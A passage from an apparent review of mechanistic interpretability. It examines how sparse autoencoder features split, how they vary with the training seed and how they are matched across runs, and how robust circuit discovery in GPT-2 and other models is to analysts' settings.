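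Their result for years is harder to classify. Some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others on years in the same decade. A latent that responds to 1954, 1964 and 1974 looks more like a discrete feature that combines with others to produce a curve than like a tile covering one stretch of a timeline. Peng and colleagues make a similar case for dates. They took twelve latents related to months from their widest Gemini SAE, discarded the latents' directions, and plotted only how strongly each fired on the 366 days of the year. The plot still showed the circular pattern of the original vectors. Because they chose the latents by inspection, this shows that latents can produce a ring but doesn't establish that they usually do.

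### Giving each latent several dimensions

If single directions are the wrong unit, an SAE whose units are groups of directions should split concepts less. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) built such an SAE in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. On each input, it keeps the groups with the largest overall activation, and a penalty discourages each group from using more dimensions than necessary.

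They first work out how many single directions a feature with d dimensions requires if at most k of them can be active on it. When k is smaller than d, the number is at least

C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the feature's strength and ε the largest error allowed. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. With two active latents it multiplies the bound by 4. Once k reaches d, d directions are enough (if activations may be negative). Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that under an L1 penalty, adding a further direction lowers the loss even when the existing ones already span the feature. They don't show this for TopK.

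The researchers compared their SAE with three ordinary ones on GPT-2 Small. All four had 24,576 directions, with 120 active at a time. In the researchers' own SAE, the directions were arranged in 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active at a time.

| Measure | Groups of six | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter tokens fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in concept families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
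| Accuracy in naming the family member from selected units | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first-letter result is the fairest comparison because that test scored single directions in every SAE. The test on families scored whole groups, so it did not count information that moved between directions within a group as absorbed. This probably explains some of the improvement. The drawbacks were slightly worse reconstruction and units that are harder to describe, as one would expect if a group holds all the weekdays instead of one.

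In Mistral-7B, the average vectors for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order within one group. Removing the part of the activation in the subspace of the group selected for months cut the model's probability of naming a month from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing random or unrelated parts had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to use the information in that group. These results do not show that six is the right number of dimensions per group. With groups of two, absorption in GPT-2's concept families rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. Group size also affects how many features an analyst finds.

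### Why the results differ

Peng and colleagues studied vectors that summarise whole texts, whereas the other experiments in this section used activations inside language and image models. A vector inside a language model belongs to one token and may have to encode spelling, position and a prediction of the next word, as well as meaning. No result yet shows that features in these vectors persist over the same range of dictionary sizes, and Peng and colleagues call this the natural next test.

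The sparsity setting explains much of the rest. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on artificial data that included a 16-dimensional feature. With 64 active latents, the SAE used about 32 latents for that feature, or two per dimension, the same ratio at which Michaud and colleagues found that the loss levelled off. With 32 active latents, it used 647 latents for the feature. A four-dimensional feature needed about eight latents at either setting. Allowing too few active latents caused the runaway splitting in that experiment, just as it caused the disappearance of "starts with a". Peng and colleagues accordingly suggest that too strong a sparsity penalty produced the many San Francisco latents that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody has retrained those SAEs with a weaker penalty to check.

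The studies also differ in which SAE's latents they count. Peng and colleagues count the latents in the smaller SAE that have a match in the larger one, while Leask and colleagues count those in the larger SAE that have no match in the smaller. These two counts can make the same pair of SAEs look mostly stable or mostly new. If 3,000 of the 4,096 latents in one SAE have one-to-one matches in an SAE with 8,192, then 73% of the smaller dictionary persists, but 63% of the larger one is new.

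Matching by direction cannot distinguish atoms from tiles either. If 16 latents replace eight around a ring, every old direction lies within 11.25 degrees of a new one, a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Matching by activation is a better test, because a tile that shrinks fires on fewer inputs. If a latent's arc shrank by a factor of 32, its new on-off pattern would correlate with the old one at only about 0.18 (the square root of 1/32). In the embedding models, 60% to 66% of latents at width 4,096 still had a match by activation in every larger SAE, including one 32 times as wide. This is the study's strongest evidence that most of these latents are not tiles, at least on embeddings.

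### What would separate the accounts

A useful experiment would count the latents for a small closed family, such as the weekdays, in increasingly wide SAEs with plenty of active latents. If the family consists of atoms, the count should level off at roughly one latent per day plus one for weekdays in general. If it is a ring that the SAE continues to tile, the count should keep rising and neighbouring latents should become more alike. Peng and colleagues report a related result for prefixes beginning with "a", where the median similarity between latents fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. That favours atoms, but the number of active latents also doubled, and there is no reason to expect prefixes to form a ring.

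One could test Dorrell's explanation by training two SAEs of the same width and L0 on the same activations, one with an L1 penalty and one with only a limit on the number of active latents. If parents disappear under the penalty but survive under the limit, the hierarchy is in the network and the splitting comes from the loss. If they disappear under both, even when the limit is high, that would be evidence against the atomic theory.

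Interventions could test whether a network uses a curve to represent a concept. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from the average position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. A blend of two separate directions could produce the same smooth change, so mixing Monday and Wednesday would be a better test than mixing adjacent days. If the days lie on an evenly spaced ring, an equal mixture of Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday, and a network that uses the ring should become more likely to predict "Tuesday". If each day is a separate atom, the same mixture should make "Monday" or "Wednesday" more likely and have little effect on "Tuesday".

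## Random seeds and the rule for calling two features the same

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so two SAEs with the same width, sparsity level and data can still end up with different latents. Any comparison between widths includes this variation. Suppose 70% of a narrow SAE's latents have a match in a wider one. If only 70% also have a match in a second narrow SAE trained from another seed, the match rate shows no effect of width.

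The seed baseline also has to be as strict as the comparison between widths. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, 73% of latents had a match in all five wider SAEs, while 87% had a match in one SAE of the same width trained with a different seed. The 14-point gap overstates the effect of width, because the first test required five matches and the second required only one. If each latent had an independent 87% chance of a match with each new seed, only 50% would have a match in all of five new runs. If the same latents matched every time, the figure would stay at 87%. Researchers would need many runs with different seeds to find out which case is closer to the truth.

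### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may not correspond to latent 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs chose the same pair and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

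By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have no counterpart, so some latents must be far more likely to recur than others.

Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 87% accuracy where it fired. Its assigned partner had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

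### Latents that recur and latents that do not

To measure how likely each latent is to recur, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its latents as

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs in which the best match for latent i has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) / 95

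On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the SAEs, so one would expect to find about 75% of the latents again in a single new run. If every latent had this probability of recurring, nearly all of them would recur in 60 to 82 of the 95 SAEs. Instead, 52% recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable. This division is a simplification, since the remaining 38% fall between the two cutoffs, but the same latents clearly tend to recur. Probably at least half of the latents in this experiment would have a match in all of five new runs, compared with 24% if they all had the same chance.

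Reconstruction depended mostly on stable latents. The researchers compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents. Stable latents fired more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Written descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar phrases.

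The null baseline used SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable over a wide range of matching thresholds, yet many still got high scores for how well a description predicted their activity. Checking for recurrence therefore revealed a failure that was not visible in the description scores.

Paulo and Belrose found that two runs had less in common as the SAEs got wider, and concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. Gerasimov and colleagues got less uniform results.

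| Model and layer | Stable, by width (16,384 / 32,768 / 65,536) | Unstable, by width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% / 36% / 39% | 22% / 16% / 9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% / 57% / 32% | 6% / 10% / 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68% / 63% / 51% | 0.5% / 0.8% / 2% |

Dead latents may explain the jump in Pythia at the largest width, since they would stay close to their random starting directions and so rarely match. Whatever the cause, an analyst can't assume that a baseline measured at one width holds at another.

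These studies also kept the order of the training data fixed, so they probably underestimate how much independent runs differ.

### How a subspace can recur when its directions do not

The subspace spanned by a set of directions is the set of all vectors that can be built from them. Suppose one run learns four perpendicular directions of length one, a, b, c and d, and another run learns

½(a + b + c + d), ½(a + b − c − d), ½(a − b + c − d) and ½(a − b − c + d).

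These directions also have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Each has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction from the first run, so no features match between the two runs at a cutoff of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same subspace (a, for example, is half the sum of the four new directions), so the seed has changed only the axes used to describe it.

Sparsity often determines which axes are better. If feature *a* often occurs alone, the first dictionary can describe it with one latent, while the second needs four. Sparsity does not determine the choice if the network's activity doesn't favour any set of axes within the subspace, or if so many features share the subspace that the SAE cannot separate them.

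Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The subspace that best fitted the unstable latents of one SAE fitted those of other SAEs almost as well. Its effective dimension was about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. But 60% is still more than 450 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction. SAEs trained with different seeds can therefore share this broad region without sharing any small set of concepts.

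Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to one plane. Latents for the other 80 features recurred in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a plane is therefore enough to produce unstable latents, though they do not claim that it explains all the unstable latents in GPT-2.

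### The rule for calling two latents the same

Every percentage so far depends on a matching threshold. Suppose five latents in one SAE have best matches in another SAE with similarities of 0.95, 0.82, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.45.

| Cutoff | Latents with a match | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95, 0.82, 0.71, 0.66 | 4/5 |
| 0.7 | 0.95, 0.82, 0.71 | 3/5 |
| 0.8 | 0.95, 0.82 | 2/5 |

At a threshold of 0.4, all five would match. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B because these values best separated latents that improved a smaller SAE's reconstruction from latents that repeated what the smaller SAE already had.

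The number of dimensions may explain part of the difference between the cutoffs. Similarities between random directions in n dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.036 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.021 for Gemma's 2,304. The cutoffs of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma are therefore both about 19 standard deviations above zero, and about equally hard to reach by chance. But the lower cutoff accepts much weaker resemblance. At a similarity of 0.4, only 16% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, compared with 49% at 0.7. A cutoff of 0.4 may work for deciding which latents add something new, but it is a weak basis for calling two latents the same.

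Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for chance matches by randomly rotating all of one SAE's directions together, which preserves the angles between them but destroys any correspondence with the other SAE. After the rotation, no pair reached the 0.7 cutoff. They also tried replacing 0.7 with cutoffs based on chance similarity. For SAEs on Pythia-70M with 256 active latents, this raised the share of matches from at most 4% to about 13–15%. The share was 66% or more for SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents, so the SAEs with 256 were much less reproducible whichever cutoff was used.

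Another choice is whether two latents may share a partner. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 with latents B1 and B2 in another SAE, and A2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.3. Many-to-one matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so both count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this gives a higher total similarity (1.35) than the reverse (1.2), and only A2 counts as shared. The choice seldom matters between SAEs of equal width. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules and got nearly identical sets of matched latents, with an IoU of 0.978. It should matter more between SAEs of different widths, where splitting gives several latents in the wider SAE the same nearest neighbour in the narrower one.

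In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, latents with similar directions usually fired on the same inputs too. The activations of stable latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates. This check was important because latents with many close neighbours in their own SAE were the most likely to recur, and they might have had more chances of a false match. Their activations agreed with those of their matches more closely than other latents' did.

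In image models, similar directions were a less reliable sign that two latents had similar effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent's contribution from an image model and, separately, that of its match, then compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, and among all pairs with similarities that high, 59%, 79% and 89% passed.

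The test is stricter than a cutoff of 0.7. Li measures how much two contributions differ at the layer where the SAE reads the activations as

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is that of the activations over all image patches, and r is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. Even at the most favourable r, the error is at least 1 − (cρ)². Two latents that fire identically but have directions with a similarity of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51, about twice the limit. A pair can pass at this layer only if cρ is at least 0.87. This simpler test predicted the result at the model's output for about 99% of pairs, so a study that needs interchangeable latents could use it instead of a cutoff on directions alone.

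### Consistency as a standard measure

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a score that needs no cutoff, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two SAEs with m latents each, it is

PW-MCC = (1/m) × max Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)|

The sum is over the pairs in a one-to-one matching, and the maximum is over all such matchings. If the five similarities above came from such a matching, the score would be 0.72.

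Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency across runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If latents change from run to run, other researchers can't replicate a finding about one of them or reuse its description, and any circuit built from latents has the same problem. They make an exception for one-off applied studies, where longer training may be a better use of the budget than a second run, but they want such studies to list the lack of a consistency check as a limitation. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability across seeds.

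On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs, which they present as a reply to the pessimism that followed Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because 0.80 is an average similarity of decoder directions, while 42% is the share of latents that pass a strict test on both encoder and decoder. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, recorded activations at a different place in the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC.

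An average hides how the similarities are distributed. A score of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that four fifths of the latents recur exactly and the rest have a similarity of zero. Song and colleagues therefore suggest reporting separate scores for latents that fire at different rates. In their TopK SAEs, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. The absolute value in the formula is also a weakness, because it treats opposite directions as identical. A latent in an ordinary SAE can only add its direction, not subtract it, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that dictionaries often contain separate latents for opposing concepts.

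### More training data

Longer training makes SAEs more reproducible, but slowly. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, in a small network trained on arithmetic, reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, while similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. The similarity levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries.

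In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues reported a similar gap in language models. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to compare each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder (BatchTopK) | Shared at 0.7 (BatchTopK) | Shared at 0.7 (ReLU) |
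|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the BatchTopK features were shared. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that an SAE's individual latents have stabilized.

The comparison has no baseline from a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens, so it is unclear how far 29% is from the highest figure one could expect. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. One of those two pairs had an average similarity below 0.2 and quite different descriptions. If the runs started from the same weights, some of the agreement in the first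 column may be left over from those weights, and the overlap between independent runs would probably be lower.

More training data may not remove seed dependence altogether. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

### Whether a useful dictionary has to be unique

Because SAE features depend on the seed, Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a list of the features the network really uses. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be good, just as both sets of axes for one subspace were. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an example in networks that solve physics equations. Matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable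 across retrained networks.

Song and colleagues reply that even a practical decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, and that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability. They acknowledge that a consistent explanation may still not be faithful to the network.

The sparsity setting that gives the most consistent features across seeds may not give the most accurate ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 reduced the share of stable features from 62% to 50%, so 32 is the better choice by consistency alone. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features because doing so lowers its error. This applies whatever the seed, so independent runs could learn the same wrong directions.

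Researchers also disagree about whether better training could remove the variation. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) argues that no amount of tuning can, because the usual loss with an L1 penalty doesn't enforce the property needed for a unique answer. That rules out a general guarantee of a unique answer, but it doesn't determine how much SAEs will vary in practice. In one of Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, trained with an L1 penalty, 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable, although its reconstruction was worse than that of TopK SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) improved consistency by computing the best few activations for each input separately instead of using a simple encoder. At least some of the variation therefore comes from how researchers train SAEs rather than from the network.

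As with width, how much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. The seed matters much more for a claim that the network has no feature for deception than for a classifier that works on new text. If a latent recurs in 30% of runs, it will be absent from a single SAE 70% of the time, but absent from all of five independent SAEs only 17% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends showing all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one arbitrarily. One practical way to do this with SAEs is to pool latents from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained an SAE built from them. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Keeping only the most recurrent latents suits an analyst who wants dependable ones, but a search for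 a rare feature should also include latents that appeared only once.

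## Cutoffs and settings in circuit discovery

A circuit is a claim about how a network's components work together to produce a behaviour. In a language model, these components are usually attention heads and MLP blocks (each containing one layer's neurons). Each component can take input from every earlier one, so even GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, has 32,491 connections. A circuit includes a small share of these connections, and the analyst's settings partly determine which ones.

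### Scoring the connections

The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification. A model reads "After Tom and Anna sat down, Tom passed the salt to" and should continue with "Anna". Researchers use activation patching to test which connections in the model matter for this. They run a corrupted prompt in which a third name, say Lucy, replaces the second "Tom", so that nothing in the prompt favours Anna over Tom. They then rerun the original prompt but make one connection carry the signal it had on the corrupted prompt. If the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom" falls, that connection mattered.

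Suppose the preference is normally 3.0, and patching three connections one at a time lowers it to 1.0, 2.6 and 2.9. The connections' scores are the sizes of these drops, 2.0, 0.4 and 0.1. A cutoff of 0.3 keeps the first two connections in the circuit, while a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring connection leaves out the second.

Patching every connection separately is slow. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual shortcut, attribution patching:

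estimated effect = gradient · (corrupted activation − original activation)

The gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to the activation, as in Han and colleagues' ranking of neurons. The estimate is exact only if the preference changes linearly with the activation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the formula to connections, and a variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

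When connections are ranked in a fixed order, loosening the cutoff only adds connections to the circuit. The top 400 connections include all of the top 200, yet the two circuits have an intersection over union (called Jaccard similarity for circuits) of only 0.5. With two cutoffs, loosening one while tightening the other can produce two circuits that each contain connections the other lacks. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) used one cutoff for components and another for connections, in circuits made of transcoder latents. Nine combinations of cutoffs on Gemma-2-2B produced circuits with an average similarity of 0.33. Some connections appeared in all nine circuits. Patching the components they joined moved the model towards a different answer by 19.4 units on average, compared with 1.6 for the same number of components with similar estimated influence.

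Another method, ACDC, tests connections one after another and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. The resulting circuit can depend on the order of testing. If connections A and B carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which is now needed. (Ranking connections by their individual effects would score both near zero and might drop both.) Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, kept the threshold fixed and changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one.

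### What replaces a removed connection

A finished circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers disable everything outside it. To disable a signal, they replace it with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a corrupted prompt. They also choose the prompts, the metric, and whether to disable whole components or single connections.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of settings. In its original evaluation, the best-known circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Under other reasonable settings, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%.

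Even the order of averaging changed the score. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and by 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90%, but averaging the two prompts' ratios gives 112.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores when they averaged the ratios.

Some of these settings change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its signal is replaced with zero, which destroys the information, but not if it is replaced with the signal from another input, which is identical. An earlier benchmark used zero replacement to define the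 correct circuit but tested methods that took replacement signals from other inputs, and the methods seemed to fail. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task.

A poor circuit can also look good if the test keeps connections that the circuit leaves out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues compared two tests of the same circuits. One kept only the selected connections. The other, which is common in circuit studies, kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the second test.

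### Multiverse analysis and the flip rate

Psychologists faced a similar problem earlier. In 2011 Simmons and colleagues argued that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data let researchers present almost anything as significant. In 2016 Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run the analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce and report all the results. The specification curve, from Simonsohn and colleagues, plots these results in order and marks underneath which choices produced each one, so a reader can see, for example, that all the negative results share one setting.

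The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which specifications count as reasonable. *IPMAN* (2026) mentions a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications whose results suggested that political science lacks robustness. But adding specifications that nobody would defend can make a sound result look fragile. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverses and kept only the specifications that fit a causal account someone was willing to defend. One fragile result stayed fragile, another had been unstable because of specifications that no such account supported, and the paper reversed the earlier verdict that the third was fragile. The share of specifications that agree is therefore not the probability that a claim is true.

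When each specification ends in a statement instead of a number, one can measure disagreement by the flip rate, which is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a given statement, and the sum runs over the statements. Suppose that, of ten specifications, five lead to one statement, three to a second and two to a third. The sum is 20 + 6 + 2 = 28, so F = 1 − 28/90, or 69%. A split of 4, 3 and 3 would give 73%, the highest F possible for ten specifications and three statements. If nine specifications led to one statement and the tenth to another, F would be 20%.

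### One behaviour, 15,840 specifications

In August 2026 Mahale applied this method to GPT-2 Small and indirect object identification, to test whether two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions of the same system, as the EU's AI Act might require of them. The study crossed six scoring methods with different replacements, corrupted prompts, metrics, size thresholds, prompt variants and seeds. A seventh scoring method crashed every time. Every option came from published software, and the plan was fixed in advance. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement, mainly about whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

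Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 4%. The most common statement, at 41%, described a distributed circuit in early layers, and the second most common, at 28%, described a sparse circuit in late layers. Regardless of circuit size, 48% of the statements described a circuit in early layers and 44% described one in late layers.

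| Held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Seed (which prompts the study samples) | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| What replaces a removed signal | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also dropped from the statement | 27.1% |

Different replacements explain little of the disagreement, since fixing the replacement lowers the flip rate by only three points. This limits the force of an objection, following Miller and colleagues, that analysts who use different replacements are studying different tasks and needn't agree. Fixing the metric has a larger effect, but most pairs still conflict.

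Circuit size matters most, though the study didn't set it directly and it resulted from the other settings. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, so much of the disagreement between early and late layers is between very large and very small circuits. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, which must be the most common one, judging by the counts. A circuit with 10,000 connections is nearly a third of the network, so placing it "in early layers" explains little about how the model works.

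The 27.1% figure is therefore a better measure of disagreement about location than 73.2%, but it probably understates disagreement among circuits of a useful size. About 40% of the same-size pairs are pairs of very large circuits, which never disagree with one another. Excluding them raises the flip rate at fixed size to about 45%.

The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. When all sizes were pooled, random circuits seemed more stable than discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%. At fixed size, discovered circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for random ones. Discovered circuits were more stable at every size up to 200 connections, but less stable from 500 to 2,000. At those larger sizes, random connections reach almost every component, so a random circuit nearly always receives the same uninformative label. Circuit discovery therefore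 does find something about GPT-2, at least at the sizes where the comparison is meaningful.

The choice of boundaries for the size categories has little effect on the flip rate. Halving or doubling all the boundaries changed the rate by about one percentage point, and the most extreme alternatives gave 70% and 77%. When size was dropped from the statement and not held fixed, the rate was 57%.

The discarded specifications are a bigger worry, because no circuit met the study's threshold in 52% of specifications and the losses were uneven. Comprehensiveness, which measures the harm done by removing a circuit, lost 0.3% of its specifications, while sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, lost 78%. One of the four metrics therefore supplies 52% of the surviving specifications. The instability remains when the failures are included. If "no circuit" counts as a conclusion,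 it becomes the most common one, and the flip rate falls only to 67%.

The study's main limitation is that it covers only one task, one software library and one model, GPT-2 Small, which is tiny and dates from 2019. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, which is about as small. It is hard to guess whether circuits would differ more or less in a larger model, which has more places for them to differ but might also have more clearly separated mechanisms.

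### Resampled prompts and changed settings

The sample of prompts can still matter, even though seeds barely affected Mahale's flip rate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from limited data. They measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on each prompt, and found that it typically varied across prompts by about half its average. EAP's approximate scores often varied by more than their average. Connections whose noisy averages fall near the cutoff can therefore easily enter or leave the circuit.

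They also rebuilt circuits from 100 resampled versions of each dataset, across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). The average Jaccard similarity was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. The average was about 0.80 with newly generated prompts or paraphrases. Resampling may have scored lower partly because it draws prompts with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them each time. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuit stability in image models rose steadily with the number of examples, so some of this variation should shrink with more data.

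More data will not resolve disagreements between methods. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must complete a date range with a later year, Méloux and colleagues varied two settings: how they averaged scores over prompts, and what they substituted for a removed signal. One combination produced a circuit of 28 connections and another a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common (a Jaccard similarity of 0.086). Each circuit reproduced the model's answer on about 80% of prompts, so faithfulness was no basis for choosing between them.

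Méloux and colleagues' other pair of nearly disjoint circuits is less persuasive. On indirect object identification, two circuits with six and nine connections shared only one, but both failed to reproduce the model's answer on 69% of prompts. Two circuits that poor can differ even if the model has only one mechanism. They measured instability, which better estimates might reduce, and distinguish it from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would leave several circuits equally well supported.

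The scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the heads and MLP blocks of five models with EAP-IG and a newer method, RelP. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

A stable circuit may also be uninformative. With EAP-IG, 89% of the components in a typical single-prompt circuit recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. Yet disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than disabling circuits for other tasks, because most of the shared components were MLP blocks that every task used. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons instead, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of a typical circuit recurred.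 The choice of unit therefore strongly affects whether a model's mechanisms look general or specialised.

### A comparison that reverses with the cutoff

Some studies compare two models by circuit size, assuming that a smaller circuit is easier to understand. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested whether a model with simpler representations also has smaller circuits. Elimadi trained two copies of the same GPT-2 Small model, one normally and the other adversarially (to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs). Both identified indirect objects correctly more than 99% of the time.

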